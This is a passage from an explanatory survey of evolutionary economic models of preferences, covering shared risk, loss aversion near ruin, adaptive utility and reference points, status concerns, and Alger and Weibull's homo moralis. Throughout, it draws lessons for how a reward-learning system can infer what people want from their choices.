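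Heller and Nehama report a reasonably good fit with measured risk attitudes. But experiments usually pay each participant separately, so the comparison works only if people treat laboratory gambles as though the outcomes were shared. The model also allows only one risky option per generation and requires a lineage that keeps producing both bold and cautious members. If children inherited their parents' attitude, a run of generations in which the risky option did well would leave mostly bold members.

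### Growth in continuous time

Roberto Robatto and Balázs Szentes objected that the difference between separate and shared risk depends on dividing time into generations. In their model, births and deaths happen continuously, and people of every age have the same birth and death rates. If a population grows at 10 percent a year in good conditions and 2 percent in bad ones, and each prevails half the time, its long-run growth rate is 6 percent. The rate is the same if conditions differ from one individual to the next, so nobody has a reason to prefer separate risk to shared risk.

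Robson and Samuelson show that the two sets of calculations don't contradict each other. The earlier factors of 0.5 and 1.6 per generation correspond to continuous growth rates of −69 and 47 percent, which average −11 percent. Shared risk therefore doesn't reduce growth compared with a steady rate of −11 percent, but it reduces growth greatly compared with a steady factor of 1.05. Which comparison matters depends on whether food affects the number of offspring in a generation or the birth rate.

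Even when food affects the birth rate, the cost of shared risk returns once children take time to grow up. If women bear daughters at a constant rate from age M onwards, and λ is the rate at which the population would grow without deaths, then

birth rate = λ × e^(λM)

If each female has 0.1 daughters a year from the age of 15, λ is about 4.8 percent a year. Suppose instead that everyone's birth rate switches between 0.05 and 0.15, but so rarely that the population settles into steady growth each time. The two values of λ are then about 3.1 and 6.1 percent, which average 4.6 percent. After a thousand years, the loss of a quarter of a percentage point a year would leave the population at one-twelfth the size it would have reached with a steady birth rate of 0.1. If newborns could reproduce at once, λ would equal the birth rate and nothing would be lost.

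The coefficient of relative risk aversion for a shared change in the birth rate is 0.66 in this case. It is 0 with no delay and approaches 1, the value for logarithmic utility, as the delay grows. For people, the answer should therefore lie between Robatto and Szentes's neutrality and Robson's original result.

Robson and Samuelson prove that small, rare and shared variations in fertility speed up growth if they affect only the young, and slow it down if they affect only the old. Faster growth raises the proportion of young people, so good times for the young arrive when there are more young people to benefit. If income mainly affects fertility, young adults should welcome shared risks to their income and older adults should avoid them. Robson and Samuelson compare this with people selling their stocks late in life. They cite evidence that willingness to take risks falls with age, but also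 a study that found no gradual decline in the proportion of savings held in stocks.

### An experiment with boxes and a laser

Since the theory depends on the details of reproduction, experiments are needed to settle whether people treat shared and separate risks differently. Ryan Oprea and Nikolaus Robalino ran such an experiment in 2024, which Robson and Robalino describe. Participants chose how many boxes to stack, from 0 to 50. A laser then fired at a random height. If it missed the stack, the participant earned a fixed sum for each box, and if it hit, they earned nothing. A person indifferent to risk would stack 25 boxes.

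All participants did the task alone and also in one of three social versions:

| Version | Who faces the laser | Choice compared with the solo task |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | The participant and 30 others, whose stacks all copy the participant's | More cautious, statistically significant |
| Positive correlation | The participant and 30 others, who have chosen their own stacks | More cautious, statistically significant |
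| Negative correlation | The same, but the participant's stack hangs from the ceiling | Slightly bolder, not statistically significant |

For any given number of boxes, the odds for the participant's own earnings are the same in all four tasks, so conventional expected utility theory predicts the same choice each time.

On average, people working alone stacked 19.5 boxes. Robson and Robalino use the utility function x^r, where x is the amount earned, and report an average r of 0.738. An r of 1 would mean indifference to risk, and lower values mean more caution. In the leader version, r fell by 0.0118, which they describe as similar to the recorded difference between men and women. The practical effect is small, since for someone with an r of 0.738 it lowers the best number of boxes to stack by about a fifth of one.

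Leaders may have been cautious because they disliked risking other people's money. That can't explain the result with positive correlation, where participants affected only their own earnings. Participants could have been imitating the stacks they saw, but then the caution should have persisted in the version with negative correlation, which used the same kind of display. The pattern fits an aversion to sharing one's luck. It also fits a simple wish to earn more than others, because people get furthest ahead when they win and others lose.

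Strictly speaking, the evolutionary models predict no reaction to luck shared among 31 people, because so few people are a negligible part of any large population. Oprea and Robalino's test therefore assumes that selection produced a rule of thumb that also operates in small groups. Robson and Samuelson suggest that such a rule could respond to a feeling of control. People fear risks more when they can't influence them, and the risks they couldn't influence may often have been the ones everyone shared.

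### Caution and desperation near ruin

Risk attitudes can also result from a person's situation, even if the person has no taste for or against risk. Prospect theory, the leading psychological account of risky choice, holds that losses weigh about twice as much as equal gains, and that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (Chen, 2026) derives similar patterns from ordinary long-run planning when one outcome is irreversible.

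In Chen's model, an agent has a stock of some resource, and the process ends in catastrophe if the stock runs out. In each period the agent chooses a safe or a risky action, and its reward is the change in the stock. The agent maximizes the expected sum of rewards, discounted by a constant factor γ. The value V of a stock S is therefore

V(S) = the higher, over the two actions, of the average of [change in stock + γ × V(new stock)]

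In one example, γ is 0.95 and catastrophe carries a penalty of 100. The safe action adds 1 unit. The risky action adds 24 with probability 0.65 and removes 30 otherwise, for an average gain of 5.1. The best plan is to play safe whenever the stock is below 30, because a single loss would then bring the penalty and end future gains worth up to 5.1/0.05 = 102. An agent that looked only one period ahead would always take the risk. The value of the stock follows an S-shaped curve, rising increasingly steeply up to about 30 units and then increasingly slowly. Limits on perception can also produce an S-shaped curve, but centred on what a person is used to.

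When the stock is shrinking whatever the agent does, the best plan reverses. In another example, the safe action removes 16 units, while the risky action adds 30 with probability 0.4 and removes 50 otherwise, for an average loss of 18. The agent gambles in the 16 states closest to catastrophe because the safe action would make catastrophe certain in the next period. Catastrophe carries a penalty of 100,000, so delaying it by one period is worth about 5,000. In all 69 shrinking environments that Chen tested, gambling was the best choice in the states closest to catastrophe.

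Chen also compares how much value the agent would lose from a bad outcome with how much it would gain from a good one. When wins and losses are equally large, this ratio approaches 1/z far from catastrophe, where z is the solution between 0 and 1 of

γ × [p z + (1 − p)/z] = 1

and p is the probability of winning. With γ at 0.95, the ratio is 1.55 for p = 0.55, 2.14 for p = 0.65 and 4.34 for p = 0.80. The middle value is close to the standard estimate of 2.25 for people.

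Chen's agent resembles a loss-averse person less than its ratio suggests. A person who weighted losses 2.14 times as heavily as gains would refuse an equal-stakes bet with a 65 percent chance of winning, because 0.35 × 2.14 is about 0.75, which is more than 0.65. Chen's agent accepts this bet whenever it is far from ruin. The ratio leaves out the immediate reward, which determines the choice when catastrophe is remote, so Chen warns against treating the ratio as a direct estimate of psychological loss aversion.

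The derivation assumes a single stock, two actions, known odds and a point of no return. A simulated agent that learned by trial and error, without knowing the odds, arrived at nearly the same values. The model leaves out framing effects and the ways people misjudge probabilities, and Chen does not claim that it explains human behaviour. The model is still a reason for a reward learner not to treat every cautious choice as evidence of a risk-averse utility function.

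### Telling the accounts apart

Suppose that a person refuses a coin toss to win 120 dollars or lose 100. All of these accounts can explain the refusal, but they differ in what would change the person's mind:

| Reason for refusing | What the learner should vary |
|---|---|
| Extra money is worth less and less | The stakes, with the person's situation held fixed |
| Dislike of sharing luck with others | Whether others win and lose together with the person |
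| Fear of ruin | The person's reserves, and whether they are growing or shrinking |
| Pessimism about the odds | What the person knows about the odds |

A learner that records only a person's own winnings can't detect the second reason. It has to include other people's outcomes in its description of each option, and even then it may need many choices, since the effect in Oprea and Robalino's experiment was small. A stock market fund falls when most people's investments fall, whereas a friend's restaurant succeeds or fails largely independently of them. Someone might therefore avoid the fund but invest in the restaurant, and a learner that assumes a single attitude to risk might treat those choices as inconsistent.

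To identify fear of ruin, the learner needs data on how close the person is to a loss they couldn't recover from, such as eviction, and on whether their finances are improving or worsening. Chen notes that a proper test would have to manipulate this trend experimentally. Records of the same person before and after a change in income would be a weaker substitute, because other things may change too.

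Robson and Robalino also mention Oprea's proposal that apparent risk aversion may partly reflect the difficulty of combining several payoffs into one value. A learner could check this by offering a risk-free sum with equally complicated parts. If the person undervalued that too, their refusal of the coin toss would be weaker evidence of their attitude to risk.

These distinctions affect what a system that manages savings should do. If the person refuses the gamble because they are one bad month from eviction, an emergency fund might make them willing to take it. A system that had recorded the refusal as a lasting preference for safety would keep their money in cash long after the danger had passed.

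## Reference points, habits and the limits of perception

The same salary can please a person who has just left college and disappoint one who has just lost a better job. Economists explain such differences with adaptive utility, which changes shape with the range of outcomes a person has recently experienced. They treat utility as a measuring instrument with limited precision, which Robson and Robalino compare to a voltmeter with several ranges. If the range is set too high, the needle hardly moves, and if it is set too low, the needle sticks at the top of the dial. Either way, the user can't tell two voltages apart.

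The models assume that utility has a highest and a lowest possible value, and that people overlook small differences in it. Both assumptions are plausible if utility is brain activity. Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, cite studies in which neurons in the brain's pleasure centres fired faster as researchers increased an electrical stimulus, but only up to a point. Neither limit would matter alone. Without bounds, utility could rise so steeply that every difference was easy to notice. If people noticed every difference, even a nearly flat curve would lead to the right choice. With both limits, the curve can be steep only in some places, and selection favours a curve that is steep where people choose often and mistakes do more harm.

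### Where the thresholds should be

In a model that Robson introduced in 2001, a person chooses between two amounts of fruit but perceives only whether each is above or below a threshold. If the amounts are on different sides, the person takes the larger. If they are on the same side, the person picks at random and is wrong half the time. Let F be the share of all outcomes that are below the threshold. Then

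probability of a mistake = ½F² + ½(1 − F)²

The probability of a mistake is lowest when F is one half, so the best threshold is the median, where that probability is 1/4. If amounts are spread evenly from 0 to 100 pieces of fruit, a threshold at 50 leads to mistakes in 25 percent of choices, and a threshold at 80 leads to mistakes in 34 percent.

A person with N thresholds does best if they divide the outcomes into N + 1 equally likely intervals. Both amounts fall into any particular interval with probability 1/(N + 1)², so

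probability of a mistake = (N + 1) × ½ × 1/(N + 1)² = 1/[2(N + 1)]

Nine thresholds at the deciles divide outcomes into ten equally common groups, and the person then makes a mistake 5 percent of the time.

In this model, an outcome's utility is the share of thresholds below it. As the number of thresholds grows, utility approaches the outcome's percentile rank, so an amount larger than 70 percent of those the person encounters has a utility of 0.7. The utility curve is steepest where outcomes are most common. If most outcomes cluster around a middle value, the curve is S-shaped, like the one in prospect theory.

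Adaptation here changes which sums people can tell apart without changing what they want. Suppose a person has nine thresholds, spread evenly over the sums of money they usually meet. If the thresholds run from 0 to 100 dollars, 42 and 48 dollars fall into the same interval and the person picks at random. If they run from 40 to 50 dollars, several thresholds separate 42 from 48 and the person always takes the larger sum. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices would give the two sums equal scores in the first case and very different scores in the second, although the person prefers the larger sum in both. A reward learner should account for this difference in its choice model and keep the reward function the same.

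Confusing 5 pieces of fruit with 50 reduces fitness more than confusing 5 with 6, but a count of mistakes treats the two alike. Netzer therefore looked for the curve that gives the highest average fitness. *Adaptive Cardinal Utility* (Robson, Whitehead and Robalino, 2022) compares the two aims. If f is the probability density of outcomes, the density of thresholds should be proportional to f to minimize the number of mistakes, and to f^(2/3) to maximize fitness. To maximize fitness, then, thresholds should be a quarter as dense where outcomes are an eighth as common, rather than an eighth as dense, because mistakes there are rare but large.

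The same approach gives S-shaped utility that adjusts to a person's environment, and Netzer uses it to explain why short-run and long-run interests conflict. *Perception, utility, and evolution* adds errors of perception to the model. Utility should then be flatter where outcomes are easy to perceive, and the best utility curve can have jumps and flat stretches.

### How utility could adapt

Thresholds that suit one environment can work badly in another. Robson and colleagues propose a simple rule by which thresholds could adapt when the environment changes. Whenever an outcome falls between two thresholds, both move one small step towards each other, and the rest stay where they are. A threshold therefore moves up when an outcome lands in the interval just above it and down when one lands in the interval just below. The thresholds settle where outcomes are equally likely to fall in each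 interval, which minimizes mistakes. The rule requires the person to register only which interval each outcome fell into.

In a simulation with nine thresholds, outcomes were at first spread evenly between 0 and 1. After 20,000 periods, the probability of an outcome below x changed from x to x⁵, so most outcomes were close to 1. With the old thresholds, this change raises average utility from 0.5 to about 0.87. It also raises the probability of a mistake from 5 to almost 14 percent, because more outcomes fall in the top few intervals. As the thresholds moved up, average utility fell back to 0.5, even though the improvement in outcomes was permanent. An outcome of 0.5, which had been average, now had the lowest possible utility.

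Psychologists call this return to the original level the hedonic treadmill. In the simulation, average utility returns all the way because the average percentile rank is one half for any distribution of outcomes. Robson and colleagues also study a modified rule that comes close to maximizing fitness. With that rule, average utility may return only part of the way, or may overshoot.

Larger steps let the thresholds adapt faster but leave them jumping around their best positions, so the best step size depends on how often circumstances change. Robson and colleagues suggest that this fits the fact that people need several years to get used to a new place but much less time to get used to the stakes in a poker game.

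While outcomes keep improving, the thresholds lag behind them and utility stays high. Suppose there is one threshold, which moves up or down by a fixed step each period, and outcomes rise by a fifth of a step per period. To keep up, the threshold has to move up in 60 percent of periods and down in 40 percent, so 60 percent of outcomes are above it and average utility is 0.6. If outcomes fall at the same rate, average utility is 0.4. A person may therefore prefer a rising income to a falling one, even if the falling income is higher on average.

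Robson and Robalino offer this as one reason pay rises with years of service. The usual explanation is that firms invest in their workers early and pay them more later to keep them. But the economists Frank and Hutchens found the same pattern among airline pilots, who get most of their training in the military, and among intercity bus drivers, whose work leaves little room for improvement.

### A reference point equal to what a person can expect

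In *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (2005, final version 2007), Rayo and Becker start from the same two limits and derive a reference point, the level against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. In their model, a forager chooses an action, such as climbing a particular tree. The harvest is the average for that action plus or minus some luck. Happiness depends on the harvest and lies between 0 and 1. The forager compares the average happiness that each action would bring, but can't distinguish two averages that differ by less than a small amount ε.

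Rayo and Becker prove that the function that best guides the forager has a single step:

happiness = 1 if the harvest reaches the reference point, and 0 if it doesn't

As ε shrinks towards zero, the reference point approaches the average harvest from the best available choice. To see why, suppose the best tree yields 10 pieces of fruit on average and the second-best yields 9, with normally distributed luck and a standard deviation of 2. The forager's average happiness would be:

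| Happiness function | Best tree | Second-best tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises evenly from 0 at no fruit to 1 at 20 pieces | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Steps from 0 to 1 at 10 pieces | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Steps from 0 to 1 at 15 pieces | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.005 |

A forager who misses differences below 0.1 can identify the better tree only with a step at 10. If a good season then adds five pieces to every harvest, a step at 10 gives averages of 0.99 and 0.98, and the forager can no longer tell the trees apart unless the step moves to 15.

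With this function, a person would be either blissful or miserable after each harvest. Rayo and Becker get smoother, S-shaped curves by assuming that the body does best at some middle level of happiness. The curve also rises more gradually if the forager knows things about the season that an inherited function can't take into account.

Habits form when conditions persist from one year to the next. If this year's conditions equal last year's plus a new random change, last year's harvest is the best forecast of this year's, so it becomes the reference point. If conditions persist in other ways, the reference point combines harvests from several past years, and people get used to a change more slowly.

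Peer comparison follows when people share the same weather. The average harvest of others then shows how good the year was, and comparing one's own harvest with it gives a better measure of one's own decisions. Nobody in this model gains from being ahead of others, which sets it apart from theories of status. When some conditions are shared and others are personal but persistent,

reference point = own harvest last year + change in the others' average harvest

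Suppose a person gathered 10 pieces last year while others averaged 12. If the others now average 15, the reference point is 10 + 3 = 13, and another harvest of 10 disappoints the person. If everything stays the same the year after, the reference point falls to 10 + 0 = 10, because the person has got used to the others' harvests as well as their own.

A person who always chooses well meets the reference point on average, so only luck makes them happy or unhappy. Their long-run happiness doesn't depend on how much they have. Rayo and Becker observe that in many languages the word for happiness is closely linked to words for luck. The result also fits the Easterlin paradox, a much-debated pattern in surveys. Richer people in a country report higher life satisfaction than poorer people do, but there is less evidence that satisfaction rises over time as the whole country gets richer.

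This is a problem for using average happiness as a measure of welfare. In the threshold model, doubling everyone's income raises average utility only temporarily, which Robson and colleagues consider undesirable in a welfare criterion. A reward learner that relied on satisfaction ratings would have the same problem, because a person's rating on an ordinary day would reveal little about whether their circumstances had improved over the past decade.

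### Decision utility and experienced utility

In 1998 the psychologists David Schkade and Daniel Kahneman found that students in Michigan and California were about equally satisfied with their lives, but the Michigan students expected Californians to be considerably happier. Schkade and Kahneman distinguish between decision utility, which guides a choice such as moving to California, and experienced utility, which the person gets after moving. They conclude that decision utility is wrong and that people who rely on it may move by mistake.

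Robson and Samuelson argue that selection could favour both kinds of utility and the gap between them. In their model, a person makes one choice, such as whether to move, sees how it turned out, and then makes another, such as how much time to spend surfing. Before the move, the steep part of the curve has to separate good moves from bad ones. After the move, it has to separate good uses of the new situation from bad ones, so the reference point for total fitness shifts. In the simplest case,

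reference point before the move = (1 + γ) × f₁ + f₂

reference point after the move = (1 + γ) × z₁ + f₂

Here f₁ and f₂ are the average fitness that the best choices would bring in the first and second periods, z₁ is the fitness the person obtained in the first, and γ is the share of z₁ that carries over to the second. Once z₁ is part of the reference point, only luck in the second period determines whether the person ends up above the reference point. Their expected utility is then one half, however good the move was.

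If people foresaw this adjustment, they would have no reason to choose well in the first period. Robson and Samuelson give an example in which a person can invest any amount x from 0 to 1, at an immediate cost of x², for a later benefit of 2x. If γ is 1, the cost carries over in full and counts twice, so total fitness is 2x − 2x². A person who doesn't foresee the adjustment invests ½ and achieves a fitness of ½. A person who does foresee it expects to get used to the cost and considers only the later benefit. They invest 1, which an observer would take for extraordinary patience, and achieve a fitness of 0.

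So decision utility and experienced utility can each lead to the best choice in their own period, and neither is a mistake in terms of fitness. Robson and Samuelson see no reason why people ought to maximize fitness, or why experienced utility should be treated as the right standard of welfare. A reward learner gets evidence about decision utility from choices and about experienced utility from later reports of satisfaction. The model explains why the two disagree, but a designer still has to decide which one the system should serve.

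The account of California also conflicts with the explanation of rising pay. It works only if people fail to foresee how their utility will adapt, whereas Robson and Robalino assume that workers foresee this correctly when they choose between jobs. Rayo and Becker discuss both possibilities. If the reference point follows a person's actual past harvests, someone who understood their own habits could gain by harvesting less now so that later harvests please them more. They would not gain this way if the reference point followed what they could have achieved.

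People also adapt to some things much more than to others. *Economic Consequences of Mispredicting Utility* reports that people adapt substantially to a higher income but not to commuting. Someone who overlooks this difference may take a better-paid job far from home, get used to the money and go on disliking the journey. The threshold model does not predict this difference by itself, because its thresholds would adapt to travel times as readily as to pay. A learner that saw only the choice of job would infer that the money was worth the journey. Asking the person about the commute a year later would give it reason to doubt that inference.

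### Comparison as a help in learning

Habits and comparisons could have another advantage that doesn't depend on limited perception. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan, in *The pursuit of happiness* (2022), used simulated agents that learned by trial and error to find food in a small grid with walls. Like Singh and colleagues in their experiments with simulated birds, they separated the objective from the reward that each agent learned from. The objective was to collect as much reward as possible, with 1 for each step spent at the food and −1 for each step on poison. The agents learned from a weighted sum:

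w₁ × reward + w₂ × (reward − expected reward) + w₃ × (reward − aspiration level)

The expected reward in the second term is the value the agent has learned for that action, so a reward counts for less as the agent gets used to it. The aspiration level is a fixed standard. Dubey and colleagues tried many combinations of weights and aspiration levels and compared the best agent of each kind. In one version of the task the agent could stay at the food once it got there, and in the other, reaching the food always sent it to a random square.

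| What the agent learned from | Average total reward if it could stay (2,500 steps) | Average total reward if it had to start again (12,500 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1,322 | 383 |
| Expectation alone | 1,447 | 385 |
| Comparison alone | 2,097 | 772 |
| All three | 2,067 | 752 |

Comparison helped because it made the agents explore. An agent with an aspiration level of 0.95 gets −0.95 on an empty square and learns to give that square a negative value. Squares it has never visited still have a value of 0, so it goes there next. The other agents give a value of 0 to both the empty squares they have visited and the squares they haven't, so they find the food largely by chance.

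The aspiration level has to suit the environment. The best level was 0.9 when the agent could stay at the food and 0.05 when it had to keep starting again. If the level is too high, every square seems bad and the agent learns a poor route. If it is −0.1, the agent gets a reward of 0.1 on every empty square and may never find the food. Dubey and colleagues also report that adding expectations helps when food is scarce or moves, and that agents with many similar options remain dissatisfied without doing any better.

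These agents were competing against others that had no incentive to explore and did so only through occasional random moves. Rewards for novelty, which helped Singh and colleagues' birds, can also encourage exploration. The simulations therefore show a possible benefit of comparison, but they are weak evidence that people compare themselves with a standard for this reason. They also show how a learner could go wrong by inferring the agent's own reward function. It would conclude that the agent wanted to avoid empty squares, when this dislike was only a means of finding food.

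### Loss aversion and the shape of the curve

Adaptive utility predicts an S-shaped curve more clearly than it predicts loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. Suppose utility is percentile rank and outcomes are spread symmetrically around the reference point. The S shape then makes each further dollar gained or lost count for less, but a loss of 20 dollars still lowers utility exactly as much as a gain of 20 dollars raises it.

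Loss aversion appears if gains are more widely spread than losses. Suppose a person faces gains and losses equally often, with gains spread evenly up to 100 dollars and losses spread evenly up to 50. Each dollar lost then lowers the percentile rank by 0.01, and each dollar gained raises it by only 0.005, so losses count twice as much. With Netzer's exponent of 2/3, losses count 2^(2/3), or about 1.6, times as much. If the two ranges are swapped, gains count more than losses by the same ratios.

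The standard estimate for people, a ratio of 2.25, is therefore compatible with adaptive utility but is weak evidence either way. Chen's model of an agent that has to avoid ruin produces similar ratios for a different reason. A ratio that changes with the gains and losses a person has recently met would distinguish adaptive utility from other explanations. A ratio that stayed near two when losses had the wider range would be evidence against the percentile model. An average over many experiments can't settle this unless it accounts for the range of amounts each experiment offered. There is more reason to design a reward learner around sensitivity that depends on recent experience than around one fixed ratio for everybody.

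It is also unclear whether the curve should affect choices between gambles. In the threshold model, people choose between amounts that are already fixed. Robson and Robalino describe a 2024 model by Netzer, Robson and two colleagues in which a person perceives each possible outcome of a gamble many times, through a curve and with some noise. If the person understands how the outcomes are related, they can work out the true amounts from their perceptions, and they choose the gamble with the highest average amount whatever the shape of the curve. The curve affects their choice only if they misunderstand the gamble, for instance by believing that two different outcomes must be the same. They then choose as if maximizing the average height of the curve.

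On this account, the risk attitudes that an S-shaped curve produces come from misunderstanding. A learner that treated the curve as the person's reward function would keep repeating the misunderstanding, even in decisions where it could have explained the odds instead.

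## Status, comparison and concern for others

A person can become unhappy with their salary after hearing what a colleague earns. In Rayo and Becker's model, other people's results matter only because they help people judge their own decisions. Selection could also have tied one person's utility to another's outcome because others' consumption provides information about the environment, because high rank brings mates or resources, or because people tend to deal with others who resemble them. Identifying which reason applies would help a reward learner, since the concern should disappear under different conditions in each case.

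### What a neighbour's meal reveals

Samuelson (2004), in *Information-Based Relative Consumption Effects*, finds that when people know too little about their surroundings, selection compensates by building a concern with others' consumption into their preferences. To illustrate how this could work, suppose a forager can stay at home or make a trip that adds 2 units of fitness in a rich season and loses 3 in a poor one. Rich and poor seasons are equally likely, so the trip loses 0.5 on average. A neighbour who has already been out eats well in 80 percent of rich seasons and 20 percent of poor ones. After seeing the neighbour eat well, a forager who applies Bayes' rule gives a rich season a probability of 80 percent. The trip then adds 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1 on average, so the forager goes.

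A forager who can't make this inference stays at home whatever the neighbour eats. Selection can correct this by making it unpleasant to stay at home while a neighbour eats well. If the discomfort is worth more than 0.5, the envious forager makes the same choices as one who applies Bayes' rule, and gains 0.5 per season on average.

Envy helps here only because the forager doesn't know what the season is like. A forager who has been told learns nothing more about it from the neighbour's meal, and without envy gains an average of 1 unit per season by going out only in rich seasons. A discomfort of 1 does no harm, because the 3 units at stake in a poor season outweigh it. A discomfort of 4 makes the forager go out in poor seasons whenever the neighbour eats well, and the average gain falls to 0.7.

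Direct information should therefore stop moderate envy from affecting choices, although the feeling may remain. Suppose a person wants solar panels because the neighbours have them. If the person loses interest on learning that panels would save very little money, they were probably treating the neighbours' purchase as evidence that panels are worth buying. If they still want the panels, something else about the neighbours matters to them.

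### Insurance, lottery tickets and rank

Luxury goods are too recent for selection to have produced a taste for each of them. Robson suggests that selection may instead have produced a concern with status, which luxuries serve. His empirical reason for including status in the utility function comes from a puzzle about risk. Many people buy both insurance, which reduces risk, and lottery tickets, which add to it. In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage explained this with a utility curve that flattens, then steepens, then flattens again as wealth rises. But their model implies that people with middle incomes would accept large gambles with equal chances of winning and losing the same amount.

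In 1992 Robson added status to the utility function. To see the effect, suppose that

utility = √(wealth in thousands of dollars) + 2 × (share of people who are poorer)

Up to 60,000 dollars, each extra thousand moves a person past 0.5 percent of the population. Between 60,000 and 80,000 dollars, where most people are, each extra thousand moves them past 3 percent. A person with 40,000 dollars then has these options:

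| Option | Utility from money alone | Utility from money and rank |
|---|---|---|
| Bear a 10% risk of losing 20,000 | 6.14 | 6.52 |
| Pay 2,000 to insure against that risk | 6.16 | 6.54 |
| Keep 40,000, with no risk and no lottery ticket | 6.32 | 6.72 |
| Pay 2,000 for a 5% chance of winning 40,000 | 6.30 | 6.74 |

A person who cares only about money buys insurance but not a lottery ticket. A person who also cares about rank buys both, because the prize would make them richer than most of the population. They would still refuse a coin toss to win or lose 20,000 dollars, since winning would leave them just short of the wealth that most people have.

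Robson points out that lotteries can grow with general wealth when status matters. If everyone's wealth doubles, a person who cares about status may buy a ticket with twice the price and twice the prize. Friedman and Savage's utility curve, by contrast, is tied to particular sums of money. Gambling also changes the distribution of wealth, and therefore people's ranks. Robson finds that a distribution in which nobody wants another fair gamble can still include a middle class, contrary to Friedman's 1953 argument.

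Competition for mates could explain why rank matters. Paul Rubin and Chris Paul proposed in 1979 that poor young men gamble because they have little to lose and much to gain by crossing a threshold of wealth. If a man needs 4 units of wealth to marry and has 3, a coin toss for 6 or nothing gives him an even chance of marrying, while keeping his 3 gives him none. Robson developed a related model in which women choose husbands by the share of wealth they would receive, but he thinks such simple models exaggerate the difference in risk-taking between the sexes.

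People may also pursue rank without valuing it for its own sake. In a 1992 model by Harold Cole, George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite, people have ordinary selfish preferences, but their relative wealth affects whom they can marry. Someone with no interest in marrying would then have less reason to care about rank, but an inherited taste for status would remain.

### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, ask which preferences survive when people meet in pairs, act on their own utility functions, and reproduce according to the payoffs. Their answer is a mixture of selfishness and a moral rule:

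utility = (1 − k) × own payoff + k × own payoff if everyone acted the same way

The number k is the degree of morality. A person with k = 0 is selfish, and one with k = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's principle that one should act only on rules one could want everyone to follow.

The value of k that selection favours depends on assortment, the tendency of people of the same type to meet each other. Alger and Weibull measure assortment by an index σ. For a very rare type, σ is the probability that a member's partner is also of that type. If people meet at random, σ is 0. For siblings it is 1/2, because a child with a rare inherited trait usually got it from only one parent, and a sibling has an even chance of inheriting it too. Teaching can also create assortment. If a new ethics course influences 40 students in a class of 100, and half of all business partnerships form between classmates,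 σ is 1/2 × 39/99, or about 0.2.

Now suppose that almost everyone takes action x and a rare type takes action y. The average payoff of the rare type is

(1 − σ) × payoff of y against x + σ × payoff of y against y

This is the utility function above with k = σ. If the rest of the population maximizes that function by choosing x, no rare type can do better with a different action.

### A prisoner's dilemma

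Suppose two people each get a payoff of 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating with a cooperator has a utility of 3 for any k, while defecting has a utility of 5(1 − k) + k = 5 − 4k, so a person prefers to cooperate when k is above 1/2. Cooperating with a defector has a utility of 3k, while defecting has a utility of 1, so a person prefers to cooperate when k is above 1/3. A person with k = 0.4 would therefore cooperate with a defector but defect against a cooperator, which is the opposite of reciprocity.

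If people can also randomize, Alger and Weibull's formula gives an equilibrium rate of cooperation of (4k − 1)/(1 + k) for k between 1/4 and 2/3:

| Degree of morality | Preferred action against a cooperator | Preferred action against a defector | Cooperation if people can randomize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 or less | Defect | Defect | 0% |
| 0.4 | Defect | Cooperate | 43% |
| 1/2 | Either | Cooperate | 67% |
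| More than 2/3 | Cooperate | Cooperate | 100% |

Steady cooperation needs a k of 2/3, not 1/2, because occasional defection does little harm even if everyone does it. A person who defects 1 percent of the time against a cooperator raises their payoff by 0.02. If everyone did the same, the average payoff would fall by only about 0.01, because two people would rarely defect at once.

An altruist, by contrast, adds some fraction of the other person's payoff to their own. If this fraction equals k, altruists in this game cooperate at exactly the rates in the last column. A learner that observed only cooperation rates couldn't distinguish the two motives.

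In other games, morality and altruism lead to different choices. In one of Alger and Weibull's examples, two people choose between two actions and get nothing if they choose the same one. If they differ, the person who chose the first action gets 2 and the other gets 1. A perfectly moral person (k = 1) picks each action half the time, because that is the best rule for everyone to follow. This person would still do so when visiting a country where everyone always picks the first action and so gets nothing. An altruistic or selfish visitor would always pick the second action, which gives the visitor 1 and the local person 2. The local people would therefore rather meet a selfish visitor than a perfectly moral one.

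Homo moralis can also be generous. Suppose chance gives one person 100 units of wealth and another 20, and fitness is the logarithm of wealth. The richer person gives nothing if k is 0.2 or less, 20 units if k is 1/2, and 40 units, half the difference, if k is 1. They give because a rule of giving that everyone followed would have helped them if they had been the poorer one.

Because assortment differs between settings, Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be moral with relatives and fairly selfish in anonymous markets. They also expect people to be more moral towards members of their own group whom they can recognize as such. A learner that estimated k from someone's market transactions would therefore tend to underestimate k for that person's family life.

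### When people can see each other's preferences

Alger and Weibull's result depends above all on the assumption that nobody can observe another person's preferences. They also assume a large population in which people can't choose their partners and are equally likely to be in either role. They assume that people have correct beliefs about how common each type is and choose the best response under their own utility functions. Homo moralis with k = σ must also have a single best response to its own equilibrium behaviour. It then resists any rare type that acts differently, but not types that act the same way for other reasons. In the prisoner's dilemma above, selfish people behave exactly like homo moralis when σ is below 1/4, so selection doesn't remove them.

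*Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* presents a counterexample to the central result and a way to repair it. The result also fails if people can settle on equilibria in which they randomize or act differently from each other. If they can randomize, any stable preference leads to the same behaviour as ordinary altruism. The general link between assortment and cooperation is therefore a more secure basis for a prior than the exact form of the moral utility function.

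When people can see each other's preferences, a preference can benefit its holder by changing how others behave. Suppose everyone in the prisoner's dilemma defects. A new type recognizes its own members, cooperates with them and defects against everyone else. It gets 1 against others and 3 against its own kind, so it spreads even when people meet at random. Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya showed in 2007 that when preferences are observable, only efficient outcomes can be stable. When preferences are hidden and people meet at random, stable behaviour must be a Nash equilibrium of the actual payoffs, meaning that nobody could get more by acting differently, so everyone defects in the prisoner's dilemma.

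The lecture slides *Recent Developments in Evolution* raise a problem for the case where preferences are observable. A selfish person who gave the same signals as the cooperative type would get a payoff of 5 from each cooperative person they met. Selection would therefore act on the signals as well as the preferences, and the slides describe the outcome as an open problem.

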